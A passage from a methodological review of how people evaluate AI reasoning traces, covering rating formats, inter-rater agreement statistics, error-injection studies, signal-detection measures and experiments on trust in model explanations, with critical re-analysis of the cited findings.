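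Popp and colleagues also estimated how many people a full study would need with each format, and what it would cost at €12 an hour:

| Format | Minutes per person | People needed to compare eight texts | Cost | People needed to compare four models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 26 | 13 | €69 | 32 | €169 |
| Yes or no | 33 | 160 | €1,044 | 382 | €2,492 |
| Best-worst scaling | 38 | 153 | €1,170 | 285 | €2,179 |
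| Pairwise choice | 61 | 187 | €2,297 | 299 | €3,673 |

The times partly reflect how much work each group had to do. People making pairwise choices judged 28 pairs on ten criteria, which meant 280 decisions at about 13 seconds each, while people giving ratings made 80 at about 20 seconds each. Best-worst scaling covered only two of the ten criteria.

Most of the difference in cost comes from the recommended numbers of people, 13 and 187. Popp and colleagues based these on the differences they had measured with five people per format, and they do not set out the calculation. Five people can give a badly wrong estimate of how large a difference is, and the researchers say that five is too few to compare the models meaningfully. The nonsensical texts also made the differences unusually large, so the recommended numbers are poor guides for a study of traces that all look reasonable.

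To test whether the formats gave valid results, they compared the human rankings of the eight texts with an automatic score for how closely each text's meaning matched a reference answer. The correlations for the total scores were between 0.55 and 0.64, and they concluded that all four formats were valid. But they had used the same similarity score to select the bad texts, three of which were nonsense. Among the ten possible pairs of the five sensible texts, the direct ratings and the similarity score agreed on the order of five pairs and disagreed on the other five, so the whole correlation for direct rating came from pairs that included a nonsensical text. That correlation shows that people can tell sense from nonsense, but not that direct rating can separate good answers from slightly better ones.

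Similarity to a reference would also be a weak check on reasoning, because a trace can closely resemble a correct solution and still contain an error such as Betty's $55. Popp and colleagues' participants judged short answers, not reasoning steps, so applying their results to traces is an inference.

### What the interviews added

In the interviews, 45% of participants said they found it hard to decide whether a text was honest. Some saw honesty as an emotional matter that rarely comes up in professional writing, and some thought they would need to know the writer's intentions. The scores include these participants' judgements but don't show that they were hard to make. Asking whether a trace is "faithful" could cause the same difficulty, because readers cannot see the process it is supposed to reflect.

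Participants also struggled to distinguish readability from fluency, and comprehensibility from understandability. Many were unsure whether to judge how accurately an answer reproduced the passage or how well it answered the question. Two people could therefore give the same text different scores without disagreeing about its quality.

Participants also complained about the formats. Three of the five people making pairwise choices found the work tedious or exhausting, and some participants began to skim the texts. Two of the five answering yes or no wanted an option such as "partly true". People using best-worst scaling complained less about repetition but found it hard to choose a best and a worst text.

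Participants reported more when speaking than when writing. During the task they mostly commented on single texts or the instructions, while in the interviews they made broader comparisons. Some needed to ask the supervisor questions before they could finish the task properly. An unsupervised online study would have recorded their scores without revealing their confusion.

### The rating page

The layout of the page can also affect the answers. Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, analysed the same 20 sessions for layout problems. The definitions of the criteria appeared only after participants had held the cursor over a small icon for a moment, and clicking the icon sent them to the top of the page. Many missed the definitions. All five people giving direct ratings were frustrated by having to scroll between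 the text and the questions. Participants used only 18.3% of the comment boxes, often after a reminder.

The team then redesigned the direct-rating page. They kept the texts in view, put the definitions under links that opened on the page, gave every point on the scale a verbal label, and asked specifically for the reasons behind each decision. Five new people used this version and wrote an average of 177 words each, compared with 52 before. They chose the middle rating in 33 of 400 ratings, compared with 59 of 400 in the earlier group, and took about 16 minutes longer. Two of the five still had trouble finding the definitions.

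The new page may have encouraged slower and more careful thinking, as Mertsiotaki and colleagues suggest, but participants spent much of the extra time writing comments, and the new labels alone could have moved them away from the middle of the scale. The consistency of the ratings, measured by an intraclass correlation on which 1 is perfect, rose only from 0.965 to 0.975. With five people in each group, such a small rise is weak evidence of an improvement. Both figures were probably high because everyone gave the nonsensical texts low marks.

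### Measuring agreement

Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two people check 100 reasoning steps. Each calls 80 of them sound, and they give the same verdict on 80 steps. That looks like good agreement, but if they had each handed out their verdicts at random, they would both have said "sound" on 64 steps (0.8 × 0.8) and "unsound" on 4 (0.2 × 0.2). Chance alone would produce 68% agreement, so:

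κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Both people called 70 steps sound. The value is low because they agreed on only 10 of the 30 steps that at least one of them called unsound. If the study is about errors, those 30 steps are the ones that matter.

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction, starting from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha values of 1 and 0 mean the same as they do for kappa. Alpha can handle more than two raters, ordered scales, and raters who each judged only some of the items. In the example above, alpha would be 0.378.

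The same raw agreement can give different scores after correction for chance. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), two annotators answered several yes-or-no questions about model reasoning. They agreed at least 95% of the time on each question, yet alpha ranged from 0.726 to 0.990. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026), two people judging whether reasoning was fully correct agreed on 96% of 50 cases. Their kappa was 0.92, which implies their verdicts were split about evenly between yes and no.

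When nearly everyone gives the same answer, alpha can fall close to zero. This happened with some of the questions in *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), and the researchers attribute it largely to lopsided answers. Readers therefore need to see the raw agreement and how often each verdict was given, as well as alpha. Many papers report none of these. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2019 review in which only 18% of 135 papers used a measure of agreement.

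### The same raters with different formats

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), unlike Popp and colleagues, had the same professional translators judge the same translations in three ways. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two without marking errors.

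| Format | Agreement (α), Chinese to English | Agreement (α), English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Marking errors side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choosing the better translation | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Seeing two translations together raised agreement between translators modestly, but it made each translator much more consistent across the two. When the same error appeared in both Chinese-to-English translations, translators marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. Readers of reasoning traces may be similarly inconsistent, objecting to a missing step in one trace and overlooking the same gap in another.

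The three formats put nine of the ten pairs of translation systems in the same order. The difference in the tenth pair was not statistically significant when translators chose between translations without marking errors. This format cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time. It also produced more ties (16% to 19% of comparisons, against about 7%), so it was worse at detecting small differences. The translators had marked the single translations a year before they did the other tasks, so experience may explain part of the difference in results.

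An earlier study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), found a larger effect. It collected separate ratings and pairwise choices for answers from Alpaca-7B, an early model. In 58% of 500 human comparisons, the ratings implied a different result from the direct choice. This figure exaggerates the conflict because it includes cases where only one format gave a tie. People also disagreed with each other when they used the same format. In pairwise choices, one annotator matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when only the annotator or only the majority chose a tie.

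The format still affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues compared two systems for selecting Alpaca's answers, one trained on pairwise choices and the other on ratings. When people judged the results by pairwise choice, the system trained on choices improved on the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the system trained on choices improved by 4 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.

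### What low agreement can mean

Agreement is sometimes low because the annotators' instructions are poor. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) asked people whether a procedure written by a model, such as a recipe, contained a failure serious enough to stop it from working. In early trials, agreement was low (alpha = 0.273), and many annotators either objected to every difference from a reference version or missed obvious failures in fluent text. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) also warn that people tend to mistake fluency for truth.

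Chang and colleagues improved the training materials, added examples of borderline cases, and selected the three people who did best on a qualification test. Alpha rose to 0.593. The clearer instructions probably helped, but so did choosing people who already understood the task as the researchers did.

Agreement also depends on how precise an answer the researchers require. When Chang and colleagues required the same three people to agree on where the first failure occurred, alpha fell to 0.307. In *MR-Align* (2025), two doctoral students labelled the purpose of each reasoning step, choosing one or two labels from a list of 15. Kappa was 0.508 when their labels had to match exactly and 0.832 when one student's labels only had to include the other's. Much of the apparent disagreement came from one student adding a second label. A shorter list does not guarantee better agreement. In *AlphaDiana*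 (2026), three people sorted steps into six types and reached a kappa of only 0.470.

In other cases, careful people apply different standards. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* traces most of its disagreements to borderline reasoning, such as a correct answer with an incomplete justification. Counting anything less than fully correct as a failure made the verdicts more consistent, but it put a small gap in the same category as a completely wrong argument.

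Judgements of overall logic can vary even more. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), participants rated the logical quality of responses to scenarios matched to their personal values. Weighted kappa was only 0.10 between participants and 0.21 between a model judge and the participants. The judge could have matched individuals better than they matched each other by staying close to the average opinion, so its higher kappa does not show that it judges logic better than they do.

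A kappa of 0.10 could come from vague instructions or from participants having different ideas of good logic. Researchers can look into which by asking participants to explain the ratings they disagree on. If one reader of Betty's trace thought "valid" referred only to the final answer, the researchers should rewrite the question. If two readers understood the question but one wanted more of the arithmetic written out, averaging their scores would hide a difference in what they need.

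## Can readers find the errors in a model's reasoning?

Two readers can agree about a trace and both be wrong. To check whether readers are right, researchers need to know where the errors are. Researchers could use mistakes that models make naturally, but would first have to find them, and the experts in Yeadon and colleagues' study often disagreed about which step contained an error. Another option is error injection, in which researchers put a mistake in a sound trace and count how many readers notice it.

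### Planting an error

Betty's problem can illustrate the procedure:

1. Start with a sound trace, in which Betty's $50 and her family's gifts of $15 and $30 make $95, so she needs $5 more.
2. Choose a step that the answer depends on, such as the grandparents' $30.
3. Make one change. Deleting the step creates an omission. Stating later that the grandparents gave nothing creates a contradiction. Adding $20 from an aunt whom the problem never mentions creates a hallucination. Writing that twice $15 is $35 creates a calculation error.
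4. Decide whether to change the later steps to match. With $35 carried through, Betty has $100 and needs nothing more. If the later steps stay as they were, the total no longer fits, which gives readers a second clue.
5. Check that the trace now contains the intended error and no others.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a similar procedure on traces that explained moral judgements. Each trace discussed a picture and a short description of a social situation. A model judge picked sentences that mattered to the verdict, and the researchers deleted one, reversed its meaning or added an invented detail. The judge then looked for unintended errors. Two people checked 120 of the altered traces and found the intended error in 95.8% and an unintended second error in 3.3%, so the answer key still contained a few mistakes.

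Choosing a step that matters requires judgement. When Lim and colleagues asked participants which step contributed most to the final answer, agreement was low for all six trace formats (α between 0.11 and 0.37).

The position of the error also affects what a study measures. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), 24 people judged 15 model outputs, seven of which had an error in the conclusion after sound reasoning steps. A reader could catch such an error by solving the problem themselves, without studying the steps. A reader who did the same with Betty's original trace would miss the false $55, because the final answer there is correct.

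### Hits, false alarms and d′

If every trace in a study contained an error, a participant could get a perfect score by always answering "error" without reading anything. Researchers therefore mix in clean traces and calculate two rates. The hit rate is the share of flawed traces in which participants report an error, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean traces in which they report one.

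Suppose one reader has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 70%, and another has rates of 50% and 5%. The first catches more errors but says "error" to almost everything. The second is much better at telling flawed traces from clean ones. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") captures this ability, known as discrimination:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The first reader's d′ is 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32, and the second's is 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64. A reader who reported errors equally often in flawed and clean traces would have a d′ of 0.

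The formula comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that every trace gives the reader a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Flawed traces give a stronger impression on average, but some clean traces give a stronger impression than some flawed ones. The reader says "error" when the impression passes a threshold. In this model, d′ is the distance between the average impressions from flawed and clean traces, and it stays the same wherever the reader sets the threshold.

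The threshold determines response bias, a general leaning towards one answer. The usual measure is:

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) / 2

A reader with a positive c is reluctant to report errors, and a reader with a negative c reports them readily. The first reader's c is −0.68 and the second's is 0.82. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), a study of decisions by models, gives a quick way to tell a change in response bias from a change in discrimination. If hits and false alarms rise together, response bias has probably changed. If false alarms rise while hits fall, discrimination has probably worsened.

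Park and colleagues also asked model judges to find the planted errors, and their results for omissions show why both rates matter. The values of d′ below follow from their percentages:

| Instructions to the judge | Omissions caught | Clean traces flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is an error | 31% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Use definitions of the three error types | 79% | 20% | 1.65 |
| Also check for a missing premise | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |

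The judge caught the most omissions with the third set of instructions, but it also flagged half of the clean traces. It was better at telling flawed traces from clean ones with the second set, so counting only the omissions caught would be misleading. The researchers did not try different instructions with human readers, who received only the general question.

### Which errors people notice

Park and colleagues recruited 800 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw one picture, one trace and one verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. The researchers prepared a correct and an incorrect verdict for every situation. A verdict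 counted as correct if it matched the majority view of the people who had labelled the dataset.

| Trace | Reported an error | With a correct verdict | With an incorrect verdict | Mean trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 2.22 |

The false-alarm rate on clean traces is 15.5%, which gives a z of −1.02. For omissions, d′ is −0.27 − (−1.02) = 0.75. For contradictions it is 0.50 − (−1.02), or about 1.5, and for hallucinations it is about 1.4. If half the traces were flawed and readers had no bias, a d′ of 0.75 would mean judging about 65% of traces correctly, and a d′ of 1.5 about 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. Because each participant judged only one trace, these values describe the group, not individual readers.

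Omissions are probably harder to notice than contradictions or invented details because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. But some of the missed omissions may not have been failures by the reader, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. People often leave out a premise that everyone accepts, and a reader who fills it in may reasonably see no error. The rate at which readers catch omissions therefore partly measures how much explanation they expect.

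Participants reported more errors in every kind of trace, including clean ones, when the verdict was incorrect, which suggests a change in response bias. Some may have treated their disagreement with the verdict as evidence that the reasoning was faulty. For contradictions, the criterion c fell from 0.81 with a correct verdict to −0.15 with an incorrect one, while sensitivity, d′, changed less, from 1.88 to 1.53. For omissions, d′ also fell, from about 1.25 to 0.56. These values are uncertain because, if the researchers divided participants evenly, the 4% false-alarm rate came from only about four people.

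The false alarms also may not all have been mistakes. A clean trace with an incorrect verdict ends in a moral conclusion that most of the dataset's labellers rejected. A reader who thinks the reasoning must have gone wrong somewhere may be right, even if no sentence in it is invented or contradictory.

Park and colleagues also looked for errors in traces that six models had written without any planted mistakes. GPT-5.2 judged the traces and found omissions more often than the other two types of error. If that is right, the most common type is also the one readers notice least. Two human annotators agreed with 92% of a sample of the labels. However, the labelling instructions had produced a 20% false-alarm rate on clean traces. In a follow-up with GPT-5.2's own traces, the judge reported errors in only 23%, and many of those reports could be false alarms, so it is unclear how often omissions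 really occur.

### Confident wording

Park and colleagues studied tone by changing a few words in each trace. Confident versions used phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that", while hedged versions used "might" and "perhaps". Participants reported errors in 50.4% of hedged traces, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Average agreement and trust hardly changed. The researchers conclude that confident wording makes people examine the reasoning less closely.

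They describe these percentages as averages across the three types of error, but the averages appear to include clean traces. The detection rates for the three types average 58%. Adding the clean traces lowers the average to 48%, close to the 46% average of the three tones. Part of the fall could therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would mean that confident wording made readers more reluctant to report errors but no worse at finding them. The effect was largest for omissions, so readers probably also reported fewer real errors. Calculating d′ for each tone would show how much of the change was in discrimination.

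### Did trust follow the errors?

Park and colleagues describe trust and agreement as decoupled from scrutiny. Trust had a correlation of 0.82 with agreement and −0.45 with reporting an error. They take this to mean that people trust a system whose verdict they like, whatever the flaws in its reasoning.

The study's own averages support a narrower conclusion, which is that people may trust a system less after finding a mistake. Trust fell from 3.23 for clean traces to 2.86 for omissions, 2.33 for contradictions and 2.22 for hallucinations, so it was lower for the errors that people noticed more often. Among participants who read a flawed trace, those who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99 on average, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the rating for clean traces. The correlation between trust and error reports was −0.45, but it would be near zero if trust had nothing to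 do with scrutiny.

The order of the questions may have strengthened this pattern. Everyone answered the question about errors first, and someone who has just reported an error may feel that a high trust rating would be inconsistent. This makes it harder to know how much trust would have fallen without that question.

There is stronger evidence that the verdict influenced trust. For clean traces, average trust was 4.45 when the verdict was correct and 1.97 when it was incorrect. Traces with an invented detail but a correct verdict averaged 3.02, higher than clean traces with an incorrect verdict. Together, the results suggest that people respond to the errors they notice, but they miss too many and give more weight to the conclusion.

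It is less certain how often missed errors coincided with high trust or agreement. The figure for omissions is 27.5% in the main results, but the appendix reports 42% for correct verdicts and 35% for incorrect ones, using the same definition.

### Does the format of a trace matter?

Lim and colleagues compared six formats of reasoning trace, which GPT-5 produced in response to different prompts. The problems were school arithmetic from GSM8K, logic puzzles and factual questions that required combining several facts. Each participant looked for errors in all six traces for one problem, some of which were flawed. Participants could pick a step, answer "No error" or answer "I cannot determine". The researchers counted "I cannot determine" as reporting an error, whether or not the trace contained one.

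| Format | Flawed traces flagged | Correct step picked | Clean traces flagged | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step trace | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Several attempts and a majority answer | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan followed by a solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Series of smaller problems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
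| Template adapted to the problem | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

Another five participants saw no difference in helpfulness. Lim and colleagues conclude that the formats people prefer are not the ones that help them most. Plain traces had the highest rate of located errors (95.5%) and the lowest false-alarm rate (7.7%), but traces with a plan won the overall vote by 26% to 22%.

The vote is weak evidence that one format is more popular than the other, because 26% and 22% of 50 people are 13 and 11 votes. If the two formats were equally popular, 24 votes would split at least this unevenly 84% of the time. Splitting the problem into smaller ones also received 11 votes.

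The false-alarm rates are also based on very few responses. The lowest, 7.7%, is 2 out of 26, and the highest, 20.8%, is 5 out of 24. If the formats made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about a quarter of the time. Plain traces also had the lowest hit rate, but only by a few responses. The sensitivity measure d′, which combines hits and false alarms, is 2.9 for direct answers, 2.8 for plain traces and 2.2 for smaller problems. Direct answers score highest, but one more missed error would put them below plain traces.

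The results for locating errors are stronger. Participants picked the correct step in 21 of 22 plain traces but in only 12 of 21 traces with a plan. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in only about 4 of 1,000 studies, but the six formats allow 15 such comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a large difference by chance. Participants did not do clearly better with plain traces than with the smaller-problems format, where they picked the correct step in 19 of 21 traces.

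These totals leave out flawed traces in which the participant did not pick any step. Including them reduces the figure for plain traces from 95.5% to 87.5%, or 21 of 24. For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the smaller-problem and template versions, so comparisons involving these two formats partly reflect differences in subject matter. The comparison between plain traces and plans is unaffected.

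Participants' opinions matched their performance better than the overall vote suggests. Sixteen of the 50 said plain traces made errors easiest to detect, more than chose any other format. Participants also rated plain traces the easiest to understand, with an average of 4.12 out of 5. However, 13 thought smaller problems made errors easiest to locate, compared with 10 for plain traces, and 16 thought smaller problems best supported critical evaluation, compared with 6 for plain traces.

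Participants who found the faulty step often failed to identify the type of error. Of the 21 who picked the correct step in a plain trace, 10 also chose the correct type of error, compared with none of the 12 who picked the correct step in a trace with a plan. Readers may have noticed something odd without being able to explain it, or the categories may have been hard to apply.

The hit rates in this study, between 92% and 96%, were much higher than those Park and colleagues found. The problems were short, and most had answers that participants could check. Participants also saw six versions of the same problem, some sound and some flawed. If Betty's grandparents gave her $30 in one version of the trace and $35 in another, a participant could spot the error by comparing the two, even if the order was randomised.

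The choice of problems limits the results further. Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats, so that differences in accuracy could not affect participants' judgements. This probably removed many of the harder problems, where models make more mistakes and readers have more need to check the reasoning.

### Can a better display help?

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, changed how each reasoning trace appeared on screen but kept its content the same. They randomly assigned undergraduates to plain text or one of three interactive displays. One divided the text into steps, another presented it as lines of code, and the third drew a diagram connecting the quantities. All three added a summary of the problem, a consistent colour for each quantity,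 and buttons for moving through the reasoning. The analysis covered 125 students, who each checked ten solutions to GSM8K problems.

| Display | Judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

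Nine of the ten solutions that each student saw were wrong. A student who pressed "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, better than the average for any display. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that they wanted to include nine types of error without tiring the students. Because each student saw only one correct solution, each group made only about 30 judgements of correct solutions, too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. The first column could therefore reflect a greater readiness to say "incorrect" as well as a better ability to tell wrong solutions from correct ones.

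The second column is more convincing because students could not work out which of four to seven steps was wrong just by being more suspicious. The share who identified the wrong step rose from 66.1% with plain text to 85.2% with the diagram. Students did significantly better on both measures with each of the three interactive displays than with plain text, but the displays did not differ significantly from each other. Since the displays changed several features at once, we cannot tell from this study which feature helped.

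The evidence on speed is weak. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result for accuracy, error location and time, which is almost certainly a mistake, since three different measures would hardly ever produce identical values. When they compared the displays in pairs, they found no significant differences in time.

Self-reports were consistent with performance. Every interactive display did better than plain text, but the best one depended on the question asked. Students rated the diagram highest for understanding the solution and identifying errors, found the code display the most engaging, and most wanted to use interactive text for studying. They were least satisfied with plain text.

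Rewriting the trace had a different result. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) prompted a model to write steps that readers could check one at a time. Each step stated its goal, the facts it used and its result, and readers could click to see which earlier steps it relied on. Thirty-seven people used these traces and 43 used standard ones. Everyone checked four GSM8K solutions by Llama 3.3 70B, an older model. Two solutions were correct, and two contained errors the model had made itself. Participants who reported an error could explain it and have the model try again.

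| Measure | Traces written for users | Standard traces |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1–7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions successfully corrected | 36% | 60% |

Only the differences in ease of use and usefulness were statistically significant. Schröppel tested only whether the ratings improved, which makes significance easier to reach than testing for a change in either direction. The difference in usefulness would probably not have been significant under the stricter test.

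Half of the solutions here were correct, so always giving the same answer would have scored only 50%. The figures for corrections include only participants who recognised at least one of the two wrong solutions. These were 13 of the 37 people with the new traces and 24 of the 43 with standard ones. The first group therefore found at most 35% of the wrong solutions, and the second at most 56%. The difference between 13 of 37 and 24 of 43 is just short of the usual threshold for significance, so the new traces may not have made detection worse. But there is no sign that they improved it, even though participants found them easier to use.

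Length may be one reason. Making each step self-contained roughly tripled the length of the model's responses, partly because of hidden formatting marks. The two groups also read separately generated solutions, so one group's errors may have been harder to find. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, presented the same reasoning in every display.

Longer traces may need more than a clearer layout. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built ReasonDiag, a tool for traces with dozens of steps or more than a hundred. It works in three stages:

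1. A language model splits the trace into sentences and identifies which earlier sentences each one depends on.
2. The tool searches the web for evidence about factual claims and translates logical steps into a formal language, so that a program can check whether they follow.
3. The screen marks suspected errors in red and draws lines to the later steps that rely on them. Clicking on an error shows the evidence.

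In one example, a mathematics student used the tool on a 97-step calculation. She followed the red lines back from the final answer and found that the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing that column's digit.

Sixteen people tried the tool on two traces. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave it 6.25 for locating faulty steps and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. But one participant complained that with many crossing lines it was "impossible to tell which node connects to which", and another said that working out the cause of an error still took a lot of thought.

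Chen and colleagues conclude that the tool helps people identify errors better than plain text does. However, they had no group using plain text, and they did not measure how many errors participants found or how many false alarms they made. The ratings show only that participants felt able to find errors with the tool.

The researchers tested the automatic detector behind the red marks, using 13 traces that people had labelled sentence by sentence. On average, it caught 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were wrong, partly because a mistake about an early step could lead it to mark many later steps too. In one trace, it found every error, but only 5% of its marks were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt caught fewer errors (66%) but was right more often when it reported one (43%).

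Chen and colleagues prefer to catch as many errors as possible, because checking a few marked sentences is quicker than searching a whole trace. This approach works only if readers reject the false marks. A reader who accepted every mark would have a high hit rate and a high false-alarm rate, and might reject sound reasoning.

Many people never see the trace that such a tool would check. Chen and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, the apps from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, while those from DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the full trace. If a summary leaves out a faulty step, users cannot find that step by reading the summary.

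## Do ratings of trust and clarity track correctness?

Asking readers whether they trust a trace, or find it clear, takes much less work than planting errors in it. But the ratings indicate correctness only if people rate right answers higher than wrong ones. Testing this requires both right and wrong answers that participants cannot easily check.

### Answers that readers cannot check

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who would know the basics of these subjects but could rarely solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a $0.25 bonus for each correct judgement.

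The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- Answer only: participants saw the question and the model's answer.
- Full trace: they also saw everything DeepSeek-R1 had written before answering.
- Summary: they saw a summary of the trace by another model, in under 250 words.
- One-sided explanation: a different model, given only the question and the answer, explained why the answer was correct.
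- Two-sided arguments: that model gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

A participant who accepts five answers, two of them wrong, has a false trust of 40%. Accepting answers at random would give about 50% in this study, because half the answers were wrong.

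False trust depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the reader. Participants with full traces accepted 75% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones, which gives a false trust of 41.9%. If the model had been right nine times out of ten and they had accepted answers at the same rates, their false trust would have been only 7.4%. The measure also ignores right answers that people reject, so it needs to be read alongside both acceptance rates:

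| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided arguments | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

The values of d′ come from the acceptance rates for right answers (hits) and wrong answers (false alarms). They are 0.67 − 0.10 = 0.57 for full traces and 0.26 − 0.10 = 0.16 for answers alone.

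### Did traces make people worse judges?

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they lead people to accept answers whether right or wrong. They report that both significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, and that only two-sided arguments made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

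Their figures do not support most of this. False trust was highest when participants saw no explanation. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that participants knew too little to judge an answer on its own. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations gave participants something useful.

Participants accepted wrong answers about equally often with a full trace (54.0%) and without one (54.2%), but they accepted many more right answers with a trace. They therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones better with traces than without, and about as well as with two-sided arguments. Both two-sided arguments and summaries led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than they did with answers alone, though the effect of summaries was smaller.

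Participants who saw traces accepted 64.5% of all answers, compared with 57.3% for participants who saw answers alone. Response bias, *c*, was −0.39 with traces and −0.18 without, where a negative value here means a leaning towards acceptance. However, with only 25 people per condition, chance could explain the higher acceptance and most of the other differences in the table.

People shown two-sided arguments accepted 57.3% of answers overall. Compared with people shown full traces, they accepted about 7 fewer of every 100 wrong answers, but also about 7 fewer of every 100 right ones. Two-sided arguments are therefore the better choice if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. With either format, only about 60% of judgements were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

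Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. The study was designed for readers who said they could not. Their judgements were 58.9% accurate with full traces, 57.0% with summaries, 56.7% with two-sided arguments and 46.7% with answers alone. The differences between the three types of explanation are small and give little reason to prefer one.

Two-sided arguments did best among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time, with 64.0% of judgements correct. They did worst among people who said they knew the answer immediately, with 61.5% correct, compared with 80.0% for answers alone. This may be because a list of objections makes people doubt an already sound judgement, but these subgroups are too small to establish that.

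### Did people find the right answers' explanations more helpful?

After judging each answer, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it helped them understand how the model had reached that answer. They said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations but 56.5% of full traces. The model that wrote the one-sided explanations was not given the trace or any other record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer. Readers can therefore find an account of a model's reasoning helpful even when it was written without any information about that reasoning.

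When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct.

The published percentages are detailed enough to work out how often participants called an explanation helpful when the answer was right and when it was wrong:

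| Explanation | Called helpful when the answer was right | Called helpful when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 62% | 51% |
| Summary | 66% | 62% |
| One-sided explanation | 84% | 82% |
| Two-sided arguments | 76% | 69% |

Ratings of "helpful" were slightly more common with right answers in every row, but they would be a poor way to identify right answers. The one-sided explanations had the highest ratings and the smallest difference in ratings between right and wrong answers.

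Participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they called the trace unhelpful. They accepted 20 of the 38 right answers and 11 of the 49 wrong ones with these traces, compared with 55 of the 62 right answers and 43 of the 51 wrong ones with traces they called helpful.

Participants decided whether the answer was correct before they rated the explanation's helpfulness, so the direction of cause is uncertain. A helpful explanation may have persuaded them to accept the answer, or they may have rated the explanation as helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

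### Trust ratings with and without feedback

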